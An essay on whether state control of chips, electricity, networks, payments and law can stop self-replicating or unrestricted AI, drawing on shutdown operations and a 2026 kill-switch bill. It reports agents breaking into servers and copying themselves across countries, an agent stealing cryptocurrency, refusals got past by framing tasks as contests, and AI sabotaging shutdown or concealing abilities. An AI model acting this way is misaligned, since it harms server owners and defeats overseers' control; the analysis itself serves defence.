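# State control of infrastructure, law and physical chokepoints as an advantage against unrestricted AI

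## What the defender controls and what an AI system needs to run

A government and the companies under its law can try to stop dangerous AI through their power over the chips, data centres, electricity, network connections and payments that AI systems run on. A state that holds its own AI to safety rules may have to deal with AI systems that follow none, and it cannot count on having the stronger AI. It can still order a cloud company to close an account, tell a bank to freeze money or send police into a building to switch a machine off. How far this control can make up for weaker AI is an open question.

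Suppose that copies of a capable model run on rented servers in the United States, Finland and India and pay the rent with stolen money. Nobody has reported exactly this, but most of the parts exist. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave a single prompt to an agent on a machine in Canada, running on Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. The agent broke into a server in the United States, copied itself there and started the copy. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human intervention. The researchers had made the break-ins easy by renting the servers themselves, giving each a single simple flaw, leaving login details where an intruder would find them and installing no defences. They think the main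 obstacle outside the laboratory is finding vulnerable servers with suitable chips.

Tom's Hardware reported in *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* that an agent under test wrote a script to look for cryptocurrency accounts whose recovery phrases were public, and took funds from one to pay a transaction fee. A small operation needs only modest sums. Air and colleagues put the rent for a machine that can run the Qwen model at $1 to $2 an hour, so three would cost roughly $2,200 to $4,300 a month.

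Each rental company can suspend the account running a copy and wipe the disk. If a company refuses or does not answer, a local court can order it to comply, and police can go to the data centre. A cryptocurrency exchange can freeze the stolen coins if somebody traces them there in time. But each of these steps deals with only one server or account, and the defender has to disable every copy. American authorities can act alone against the server in the United States, but they need help from Finland and India for the other two.

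### Restricted and unrestricted AI

A restricted AI is a system whose owner limits what it may do, for safety or legal reasons, which makes it somewhat less capable or slower. An unrestricted AI has no such limits, either because nobody controls it or because its operator has removed them. The defender is a state and the companies under its law, which use restricted AI to stop harmful AI systems. The opponent is the unrestricted system and anyone who runs or shelters it.

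Researchers can sometimes measure how much a restriction reduces what a model accomplishes. Air and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI, to break into a test server and install a working copy of a Qwen model there. It refused in 46 of 82 runs and succeeded in 12 of the other 36. Had it complied every time and succeeded at the same rate, it would have installed about 27 copies. A defender looking for holes in its own network will ask its AI to take many of the same steps, and may meet the same refusals. Refusal rates differ a good deal between models. Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic, refused in only 4 of 40 runs and succeeded in 29 of the other 36.

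Restrictions can also cause delays. The open-weight agents in the experiment ran in a mode that skips the usual request for human approval before each command. An owner who keeps that request in place has to wait for a person to approve each command.

Developers treat safeguards as a limit on what a model can do. *Rogue AI* (Furze, 2026) describes how OpenAI relaxed some of its cybersecurity safeguards in July 2026 to measure its models' full capabilities. OpenAI relied on an isolated environment to keep the models off the internet, but the isolation failed.

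It takes little effort to remove the restrictions from an open-weight model, which is a model whose weights (trained parameters) anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. Air and colleagues note that further training can undo a model's safety training. Often even that is unnecessary. One of the larger Qwen models they tested refused 77 of 124 runs in the first stage, but it refused inconsistently, and the researchers could get past the refusals by presenting the task as a hacking contest or a safety evaluation.

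### What a system needs to keep running

An AI system needs a few inputs to run, whatever its purpose, and the defender can cut off or seize each of them.

- **Model weights:** the state can require developers to guard them and websites to take them down.
- **Chips:** export authorities can block their sale, and cloud companies can stop renting them out.
- **Power and cooling:** the grid operator or the owner of the building can disconnect the site.
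- **A network connection:** internet providers can block the server's address or shut off its line.
- **Money:** banks and cryptocurrency exchanges can freeze accounts and refuse payments.
- **Human helpers, in some cases:** police can arrest the people who sign contracts, install hardware or pass identity checks on the system's behalf.

How much a defender gains from controlling a resource such as electricity depends heavily on what the AI system is doing. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes training a model from inference, which is running a finished one. Large training clusters can draw hundreds of megawatts, and the operator can hardly move the job elsewhere because thousands of chips must work in step. Inference is easier to move. The copies in the example only do inference, each on one chip that draws a few hundred watts, which no power company would notice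 among its other customers' usage. Controlling electricity therefore gives the defender a strong advantage against an opponent that trains large models or runs big fleets of them, but it helps little in finding a single copy.

According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a study of AI agents that support themselves, an agent can survive only if its expected revenue covers the cost of inference, computing, storage and transaction fees. The defender can cut what the agent earns or steals, or raise what it pays. An agent also has no legal identity as a person, which makes an ordinary bank account hard to get, so the study predicts that agents will hold and spend cryptocurrency instead. They would then need suppliers who accept it.

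### Three kinds of opponent

The same lever can be decisive against one opponent and useless against another, and three kinds need separate treatment.

A rogue AI with no owner acts outside the control of its developers and users, and no person or organisation backs it. As of October 2026 this was still hypothetical. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) reports that AI systems have already broken into other people's systems and out of a test environment, but lists full escape as something that has not yet happened. In the incidents so far, a company still owned the model and could turn it off. *There are no “rogue” AI agents* (Higgins, 2026) rejects the word "rogue", arguing that it excuses companies such as OpenAI, whose agents had apparently not been restricted from entering outside servers. The objection has force for the incidents the paper discusses, because a court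 is the obvious place to start when it can reach the owner, but it does not settle what to do about a copy that nobody owns. The defender cannot fine or arrest such a copy, but the copy also has no lawyer, police force or government to protect it.

Dealing with a criminal group that runs an open-weight model is closer to ordinary police work. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on a malicious agent that looked for exposed language models to hijack and recruited other agents to mine cryptocurrency. Mining pays into somebody's wallet, so the agent was more likely part of a criminal operation than acting on its own. Furze mentions a government in the Asia-Pacific region that lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents. People who run such operations spend money, make mistakes and fear prison, so the defender has ways to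 stop them that would not work against software with no owner. But they can also repair what the defender breaks, by renting new servers or restoring the model from a backup.

The hardest opponent is a system that a rival state runs or shelters. Air and colleagues expect state-aligned groups to have reasons to use self-copying agents, such as espionage and evading sanctions. In a haven, a territory whose authorities cannot or will not act against an AI system there, the defender's warrants have no force, and the local grid, banks and police may work for the other side. The defender can then act only on what has to cross the border, such as imported chips or foreign payments.

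### Advantages other than computing power

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI systems. A state that owns more chips than its opponent has a compute advantage because it can train larger models or run more copies at once. The ability to stop an opponent from getting chips is a non-compute advantage, which a state can have even if it owns few chips itself. The right to search a building or compel a bank to cooperate is another. Non-compute advantages rest on law, geography and the position of companies in a supply chain.

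Using a chokepoint can change the balance of compute. Suppose a defender has 1,000 chips and its opponent rents 3,000 from cloud companies. If companies under the defender's law stop renting out 2,500 of those chips to the opponent, the opponent is left with 500. The defender goes from having a third of its opponent's compute to having twice as much, without buying anything. This only works if the companies can tell which customer is the opponent.

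Having a legal power is also different from being able to use it. Cruzes distinguishes legal sovereignty, which covers jurisdiction, ownership and compliance, from operational sovereignty, which is the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and act on it. He is writing about countries that want to run their own AI, but the distinction applies to a country that wants to stop someone else's. A judge can sign an order against a data centre in an afternoon, but somebody must still work out which machines it covers and have the access to turn them off.

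### Chokepoints

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gives the best-known account of how states come to hold such advantages. It describes economic networks as nodes, such as banks or internet exchanges, joined by ties that are very unevenly spread. New members prefer to connect to nodes that already have many connections, a service becomes more useful as more people use it, and central firms learn faster than the rest. As a result, most of the traffic flows through a few hubs. Businesses built these hubs for efficiency, with no thought of state power, but a state can exploit a hub if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over it and the laws and agencies to compel its operators to comply.

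A state in such a position can watch what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few observers can see everyone. It can also limit or punish others' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

A state may be able to watch a network without being able to cut others off from it, or the reverse. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States collected enormous amounts of data from the internet companies and cables on its soil. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, said "This is a home game for us." The United States did not cut other states off, partly because it thought an open internet served its interests and partly because it had few legal means of forcing technology companies to do so. For a defender against AI, watching and cutting off can conflict.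 A cloud company that quietly watches a suspicious account may learn where the AI's other copies are, but it can no longer watch the account once it closes it.

This theory may not fully apply to AI. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the phenomenon as a condition in which an actor uses its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. Governments and criminals bargain, but a rogue AI with no owner may not, or may have nobody who can make a promise on its behalf, so a threat to cut it off might achieve nothing. Against such an AI, a hub is useful for actually withholding resources and for seeing where they go.

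A chokepoint is a place that a needed supply must pass through, that few parties control and that nobody can quickly replace. Many things that look like chokepoints are not. Farrell and Newman give the example of the world oil market, which is too varied and liquid to have a single point of control. Applied to AI systems, their theory and cases suggest five tests for a chokepoint.

1. **Few controllers.** One company, or a few governments that agree with each other, can decide for the whole supply.
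2. **Visibility.** The controllers can tell the opponent's use from everybody else's.
3. **No quick substitute.** The opponent cannot get the same thing by another route before the loss hurts it.
4. **Speed of action.** The controllers can act before the opponent has moved or copied itself.
5. **Tolerable cost to the defender.** The defender and its allies can live with the harm to ordinary users and with any retaliation.

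SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to send each other payment instructions, is a clear chokepoint by most of these criteria. It is a single cooperative based near Brussels, and by 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Visibility is good because every message names the banks involved. Farrell and Newman recount that SWIFT refused in 1992 to give its records to the Financial Action Task Force, an international anti-money-laundering body, but gave way after 2001, when the US Treasury subpoenaed data on terrorist financing. In 2012, under pressure from the United States, the European Union barred SWIFT from serving Iranian banks on the EU sanctions list. Iran's major banks, including the central bank, lost access to the international payment system and had no comparable alternative. Iran later made lifting the ban a priority in the talks on its nuclear programme.

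Whether a financial cut-off is fast enough depends on the opponent. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012, about six weeks after an American campaign group publicly demanded it in a letter. That is quick for sanctions against a country, which cannot relocate, but the AI agents that Air and colleagues tested needed only 30 to 60 minutes to make each copy of themselves. The political damage from the cut-off was tolerable in 2012, when Europe and the United States agreed on it, but the risk has grown since. After Washington threatened in 2018 to use the measure again over European objections, Germany's foreign minister began to talk of separate European payment channels. Farrell and Newman warn that overuse may drive allies away from the networks that give the United States its power.

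Hugging Face, the public website from which many people download open-weight models, is a false chokepoint for any model already in circulation. One company controls the site, it could delete a dangerous model quickly, and the loss of one model would do limited harm to other users. Visibility is only partial, since the site may know who downloads a file but not what they do with it. Deletion would still fail to stop the model, because the weights can be obtained elsewhere. In most of the successful runs by Air and colleagues, the agent copied the weights directly from the machine it was already on. In a smaller number, it noticed that the same model was on Hugging Face and downloaded it from there, though nobody had suggested this. Deleting the file would have closed only the less common of these two routes, and anyone who had downloaded it earlier could put it online again.

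### Stock and flow

The Hugging Face case depends on the difference between what an opponent already has, its stock, and what it still has to obtain, its flow. Weights are almost entirely stock. Air and colleagues observe that each finished copy carries the full model and has no external dependencies, which is true of its software, but the copy still needs flows of electricity every second and rent every month. A rented chip is also a flow, because the owner can end the rental. A chip that the opponent has bought and installed is stock, and a ban on new sales doesn't affect it until it breaks or falls too far behind newer ones.

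When the defender cuts a flow, the opponent lives off its reserves. For money the arithmetic is simple. If S is the opponent's savings, c its monthly costs and r the monthly income that still gets through, the savings last

T = S / (c − r)

months, as long as costs exceed income. If income covers costs, the savings never run out. Three rented machines at the upper price of $2 an hour cost about $4,300 a month. An agent with $20,000 in stolen cryptocurrency could keep them running for more than four and a half months after the defender had stopped all of its income, and for about nine if it could still earn half of what it spends. Freezing the savings themselves would be far quicker, but the defender first has to find them in a place where somebody can freeze them.

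Opponents differ in how much they already have and how much they must keep getting from others. A rogue AI on rented servers may own nothing except its weights and some cryptocurrency, so it is vulnerable to anyone who can cut off something it needs continuously. A gang that hijacks other people's computers uses electricity its victims pay for, so cutting off its income will not stop the machines, though telling the victims might. A rival state with a warehouse full of chips and its own power stations can keep going for years after an export ban. The defender can reach hardware that an opponent already has only through seizure, sabotage or the owner's consent, and each of these requires knowing where the hardware is.

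## The argument that control can make up for weaker AI

A defender with restricted AI can try to compete with its opponent or try to stop it. The best-known argument about competing comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He supposes that unaligned AI, whose goals differ from what people want, controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI has, and each group could gather resources the same way the AI does. If the AI and the 99 groups all do equally well, each ends up with 1% of the resources, and the humans keep their 99%.

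This argument only works if people can copy what the AI does. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much influence. He finds this plausible for most ways of gathering resources, because an aligned AI can do the same things and pay the money into a different bank account.

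### Copying an opponent and stopping it

The 99% figure is based on a theorem in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each player picks an action and the rules divide one unit of some good among the players. The division may also depend on facts that no player knows. The game is symmetric if two players who swap actions also swap shares. Taylor proves that in a symmetric game, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the good, whatever the unknown facts turn out to be. For k = 100, that is 99%.

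To prove it, Taylor splits the majority into k − 1 teams, each as large as the rival coalition. Each team chooses its moves using the rival's method, independently of the other teams. By symmetry, every team expects the same share as the rival, so the rival can expect at most 1/k.

The theorem guarantees the majority only a roughly proportional share, and only if it knows its rivals' strategies. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that in some games a coalition of nearly two thirds of the players cannot get more than half of the good. Taylor also warns that the right action in real life depends on a player's circumstances, so it is unclear what copying someone else's strategy would mean.

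Restrictions on AI make it harder still to copy an opponent's strategy. An opponent may pay its rent with stolen cryptocurrency and hijack strangers' servers, but a defender that obeys its own laws cannot let its AI do the same. Christiano lists eleven ways his assumption could fail, including reckless opponents and the fragility of human bodies, and he considers a failure to align AI the most important. Another of the eleven is a difference in effort. If an AI with 1% of the resources devotes all of them to gaining future influence, and humans devote only a tenth of theirs, the AI could end up with about 10% of the influence. A government that owns many chips but assigns few to defence has the same problem.

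Christiano ends the essay by noting that a large coalition of humans does not have to copy anyone, since "a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad". He does not develop the point, but it is important for a defender with weaker AI, because stopping an opponent may take less skill than matching it. An AI that breaks into a server has to find a flaw, exploit it and avoid being noticed. The company that owns the server can end the intrusion by turning the machine off, even if nobody there understands how the AI got in.

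Another of Taylor's theorems comes closer to this situation. She constructs a game in which every player picks one of k actions and the good goes to those who picked the most popular one. A majority secretly agrees on a random action, so its members always win. Outsiders get a share only if they guess that action, which they have a 1 in k chance of doing. With 100 possible actions, 51 players out of 100 can expect at least 99% of the good. They win without copying anyone, because their choice decides who gets the good, much as a bank's choice decides whose transfer goes through. Taylor proves only that such games exist, so whether a contest with an AI system resembles one depends on how much the defender controls.

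### Five premises

For control to make up for weaker AI, five things have to be true, at least roughly:

1. The opponent depends on inputs from outside.
2. Those inputs pass through points that the defender controls.
3. The defender can find the opponent.
4. The defender can act in time and at a bearable cost.
5. The opponent cannot rebuild faster than the defender removes it.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler similarly argues that a well-prepared world need not fall to superintelligent agents with hostile goals. He distinguishes "supercapabilities", which are abilities that seem enormous by present standards, from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "superpowers", which an agent has only if its abilities far exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined. An AI could therefore be brilliant at hacking and still have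 no superpower if everyone else had secured their computers.

However, Drexler's defenders have superintelligent-level AI of their own, and they build their defences before anyone opposes them. His report gives some support to the idea that preparation and physical security can contain a very capable system, but it does not show that a defender with the weaker AI can do this.

### Dependence and control

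Today's AI systems would soon stop running without people to maintain the power stations and data centres. Ajeya Cotra, in her newsletter *Planned Obsolescence* (2026), calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. It would need robots to repair the power supply, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and probably will within ten, at which point the argument's first premise would no longer hold.

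The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees with Cotra in their debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026). He puts the chance that AI will no longer need humans within 20 years at under 10%, and his median estimate is 50 years. Lee stresses that robots break down and are expensive to repair, and that much industrial knowledge exists only in workers' heads. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, he says, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more intelligent systems will work out the rest by trial and error.

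Even on Cotra's forecast, the premise probably holds for some years. But an AI that needs people might not need the defender's cooperation. Cotra and Lee discuss a stage when an AI does all the planning and directs human workers through cameras and earpieces. Cotra suggests a few thousand people might be enough if robots did most of the physical work, while Lee thinks it would take tens of millions. An AI might pay, deceive or threaten these people, and some of them would live outside the defender's territory.

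An AI's dependence on human-controlled resources can also shrink gradually. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026), which is about machine-run industry in space, calls this dependence "neither binary nor permanent". But it predicts that such an industry would benefit from Earth's factories, energy and equipment for most of its build-up. A defender that wants to use this dependence therefore has to act early.

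Most of the inputs have many sellers, which weakens the second premise, that the inputs pass through points the defender controls. The kind of agent that *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes still depends on suppliers, but it can replace any one of them. If a cloud company closes the agent's account, the agent can open another with a competitor.

The defender does not need to control every input, though, because at each site it can cut whichever one it controls best. But it has to do this at every site, because the opponent can keep operating from a single site where all the inputs still work. The premise is therefore fairly strong against a large fleet, since few places other than commercial data centres can house thousands of chips, but much weaker against a handful of machines.

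### Finding the opponent and acting in time

Having weaker AI probably hurts the defender most in finding the opponent. A copy of the opponent that only does inference looks much like any other customer's program, and a more capable system will usually be better at hiding. The defender may not even know it has an opponent, in which case Christiano's majority has no reason to act.

Drexler suggests monitoring physical resources to put a reliable upper limit on what an untrustworthy actor could do. For AI systems, this would largely mean keeping track of chips. If a defender knows where nearly all large groups of chips are and who uses them, it can limit how big a hidden fleet could be without guessing what the opponent is planning. Inspections and company records can provide much of this information, and a state can demand both. The method is far less useful against small models, because a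 register of large clusters would miss copies that need only one chip each.

Computer worms are the obvious precedent on speed. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) report in *Internet Quarantine* that the Code-Red worms of 2001 infected hundreds of thousands of machines very quickly. Finding, containing and repairing each machine was enormously expensive. A defender that needed a separate court order for every machine could not have contained the worms in time.

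Moore and colleagues analyse containment systems by their reaction time, containment strategy and how widely they are deployed. A defender can settle much of this before an attack. For instance, a government could agree with cloud companies on what evidence justifies suspending an account, and give each company a contact who can answer at night. An AI model also spreads more slowly than a worm, because it has to find a machine with a suitable chip and transfer a large file. A prepared company could act within the 30 to 60 minutes that the agents in Air and colleagues' study needed to make each copy, but a court new to the case probably could not.

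How much harm a defender does by acting depends partly on how good its AI is. Drexler notes that crude security measures may require strong interventions or strict limits on people's physical resources, while better-designed ones can be milder. Suppose the opponent is using one of 500 servers in a building. If the defender's AI can identify the server, the defender turns off only that one. Otherwise, control of the building still lets the defender stop the opponent, but it may have to turn off all 500 servers and cut off service to 499 innocent customers.

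An opponent can also try to threaten more harm than the defender is willing to accept. Christiano imagines a minority of 1% threatening to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything, a strategy the majority cannot copy. An opponent inside a hospital network could make a smaller threat of the same kind. The defender's best response is to act before the opponent has anything to threaten people with, which again requires finding the opponent.

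### Growth and removal

Christiano's 1% is a share at one moment, and it can grow. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could come to have greater numbers and more resources than humans. A defender will still lose if the opponent replaces machines faster than the defender shuts them down.

A simple model makes the fifth premise more precise. Let N0 be the number of chips the opponent starts with and t the time in days. The opponent's running compute grows at rate g, and the defender removes it at rate h. Then

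N(t) = N0 × e^((g − h)t).

If the opponent's compute doubles every 30 days when nobody interferes, g is ln(2)/30, or about 2.3% a day. The table shows what happens to an opponent that starts with 1,000 chips. The numbers are illustrative, not a forecast.

| Share of running chips removed each day | Chips after 180 days |
|---|---|
| 0% | 64,000 |
| 1% | about 10,600 |
| 2.3% | about 1,000 |
| 3% | about 290 |
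| 5% | about 8 |

If a defender removes 1% of its opponent's chips a day, the opponent grows more slowly but still doubles every 53 days. At 3% a day the opponent shrinks, but it takes about 100 days to halve and would take almost three years to go from 1,000 chips to one. This modest difference in the removal rate decides whether, after about six months, the opponent is ten times its original size or less than a third of it.

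The removal rate depends on both the defender's AI and its control. As a rough approximation, h = f × s, where f is the share of the opponent's chips that the defender finds each day and s is the share of those it can actually shut down. Consider two defenders:

- The first has excellent AI and finds 5% of the chips each day, but it can shut down only a fifth of what it finds because most owners ignore its requests. Its removal rate is 1%.
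- The second has restricted AI, which waits for human approval and refuses some searches, so it finds only 4%. But it can compel cloud companies to act and send police to the building, and it shuts down three quarters of what it finds. Its removal rate is 3%.

After 180 days the first defender faces about 10,600 chips and the second about 290, so in this example control more than makes up for weaker AI.

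However, a defender cannot shut down more chips than it finds, so h can never exceed f. If restricted AI finds only 2% of the chips each day, the opponent keeps growing even if all of those chips go offline at once. The defender must then either find more chips by means that do not depend on its AI, such as customer records and inspections, or reduce g by making new chips harder to get. A more capable opponent will raise g by breaking into servers faster and lower f by hiding better.

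Another assumption of the model is that the defender is equally likely to remove any chip. Suppose instead that 50 of the 1,000 chips are in a haven where nobody removes anything, and that the opponent can keep adding chips there at the same rate. After 180 days, the haven holds 3,200 chips. The defender's 3% removal rate has reduced the other 950 to about 275, but the opponent's total has more than tripled. If the haven has room for only 50 chips and the opponent has to put all new ones elsewhere, the number outside the haven falls towards about 170 and stays there. The defender can't remove every chip, but it can keep the total small if it stops new chips from reaching the haven.

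The two rates would not stay constant. The model puts no limit on supply, and at a 30-day doubling time 50 chips would become about a billion in two years, which nobody could manufacture or power. Scarcity would slow the opponent long before that. Removal would probably slow too, because the defender will tend to find the easiest targets first, leaving the best-hidden chips. Counting chips can also understate growth. Cotra notes that AIs could at first multiply by distilling themselves into smaller models, which would let more copies run on the same hardware.

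*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) uses an equation of the same form but counts active AI systems instead of chips. When the agents work independently, the population grows exponentially if each agent's chance of adding new ones is high enough to outweigh the losses, and declines otherwise, regardless of its size.

Group size matters when agents cooperate, because a larger group is better at breaking into computers. The growth rate therefore rises with group size, which creates a critical population. Groups below it die out and groups above it grow, even though their individual agents are equally capable. Ecologists call this the strong Allee effect. In Crawley and Tanaka's worked example, the critical population is about 463. A group of 16 agents succeeds in 10% of its attempts to expand, but would need to succeed in 20% to keep up with its losses.

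If real agents behave like this, the defender only has to get the population below the threshold and keep up the same rate of losses, which is easier than destroying every copy. But waiting is more dangerous, because a group that has passed the threshold grows faster as it gets larger.

Nobody knows where the threshold lies for current systems, or whether they have one. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and chose its numbers for illustration. They check it against published results on finding working exploits and on difficult web searches, but those results cover groups of only 1, 4 and 16 agents, while OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem.

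The worked example suggests that small changes in the removal rate could matter even more than in the simple model. If the defender raises the agents' losses by a quarter and nothing else changes, the group needs to succeed in 25% of its attempts, and the critical population under Crawley and Tanaka's formula rises from 463 to about 2,900. A group of 1,000 agents would then die out instead of taking off.

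## Legal power to order shutdowns, searches and seizures

A company that finds a harmful AI system on someone else's server usually may not shut it down, even if it knows how, because breaking into the server would be a crime in most countries. A judge, however, can allow police to enter a building or a computer and seize or delete what they find. Officials can order a company to shut down a service it would rather keep running. An order also protects those who want to help, such as an internet provider that might otherwise be sued for handing over a customer's records.

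Legal permission to stop a program can come many months after the technical means to do it. In September 2023, according to Courthouse News, the French security company Sekoia discovered the server from which hackers controlled PlugX, a program that steals information from infected computers. Sekoia found that PlugX would delete itself if the right command came from that server. But the infected computers belonged to thousands of people who had not agreed to let anyone access them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports that by December 2024 there was a legal framework for the clean-up, and that ten countries had taken part. The operation sent 59,475 deletion commands to 5,539 internet addresses.

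### Deleting software from private computers

The FBI ran the American part of the PlugX operation under nine warrants. The Justice Department obtained the first in August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. In that time the FBI deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. Most of the owners did not know they had it. The FBI had first tested the deletion commands to make sure they would not disturb anything else on the computers.

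Investigators can use one warrant for many computers. Since December 2016, American rules of criminal procedure have let one judge approve remote access to damaged computers in five or more judicial districts. The nine PlugX warrants covered roughly 470 computers each.

In April 2021, with permission from a federal court in Texas, the FBI deleted web shells from hundreds of hacked Microsoft Exchange email servers. Hackers had left behind these small programs, which let an intruder return, and the servers' owners had not removed them. The FBI did not repair the flaw that had let the hackers in.

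In 2023 Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, was using hijacked routers in homes and small offices to hide its attacks on American infrastructure. That December, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, the FBI deleted the malware from hundreds of these routers and blocked their contact with the machines that controlled them. The protection lasted only until the owner restarted the router, and most of the routers were too old to get security updates, so the hackers could infect them again.

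These operations are good evidence that a state can lawfully clean up thousands of private computers, even when another state backs the intruders. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China* describes how the FBI disrupted a network of more than 200,000 hijacked devices, even though its operators tried to stop the operation.

Court-authorised malware removals like the PlugX operation are weaker evidence about AI systems that copy themselves. PlugX took commands from whoever held its control server, so one seizure gave the police a way into every infected machine. The copies that Air and colleagues' agents made had no such server and no built-in command to delete themselves. A warrant could still authorise the FBI to remove them, but the FBI would have to find another way into each machine or get the owner's help. A capable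 agent might also repair the flaw it used to get in, which would stop the police from using it.

### The order against Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two newest AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide in less than seven hours. The Commerce Department's letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it had to cut off everyone. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* puts the worldwide shutdown at midnight.

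The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

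Commerce used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, in which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation would need. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein notes that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not have to, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

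The legal basis for the order was doubtful. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to nearly every foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also questions whether answering a prompt exports anything. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, but only if the company releases the actual technology. A Fable user receives answers and never sees the model's weights. Commerce's export-control bureau stated in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

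Commerce could answer that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. The essay argues that this is unconvincing because programmers can also, with great effort, work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the rules do not treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on similar grounds.

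A doubtful legal power can still be effective if the company obeys before contesting it. Anthropic objected publicly but complied. On 26 June, Commerce exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

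The shutdown harmed people who had done nothing wrong. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe businesses that had built the models into their work and had to stop in the middle of tasks. France's president warned that European governments could not rely on models that might become unavailable overnight. CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, argued that the order hurt cyber defenders. The order took away a restricted AI, with its safeguards, and left every unrestricted model running. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of milder remedies and of a standard process for judging such risks.

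The case was about as easy a test of state control as there could be. The developer was American, it cooperated, and it kept the weights on servers it controlled, so a single letter could affect every user. An opponent that controls its own copy of a model can ignore such a letter.

The order could also have rested on emergency economic powers. After declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, a US president can block many transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury has already used these powers to stop companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia, according to the Harvard Law Review. They would suit a case in which a foreign gang runs the AI and rents American servers, but would fit a rogue AI with no owner poorly, since there may be no foreign person whose interest the Treasury can block. The law that grants these powers also bars controls on "informational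 materials", which may include a model and its answers.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in the House that would give the government explicit power to order shutdowns. In a press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models.

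The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress, would cover companies that run an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. To be covered, a company must also offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Homeland Security would have to write rules requiring these companies to keep the ability to stop the model from running, cut off its users, suspend a single account and shut the system down.

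The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill counts four kinds of event, provided they happen outside structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
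- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights without permission.

The company would have to obey as soon as practicable, and officials could inspect its premises to check compliance. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not reply within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

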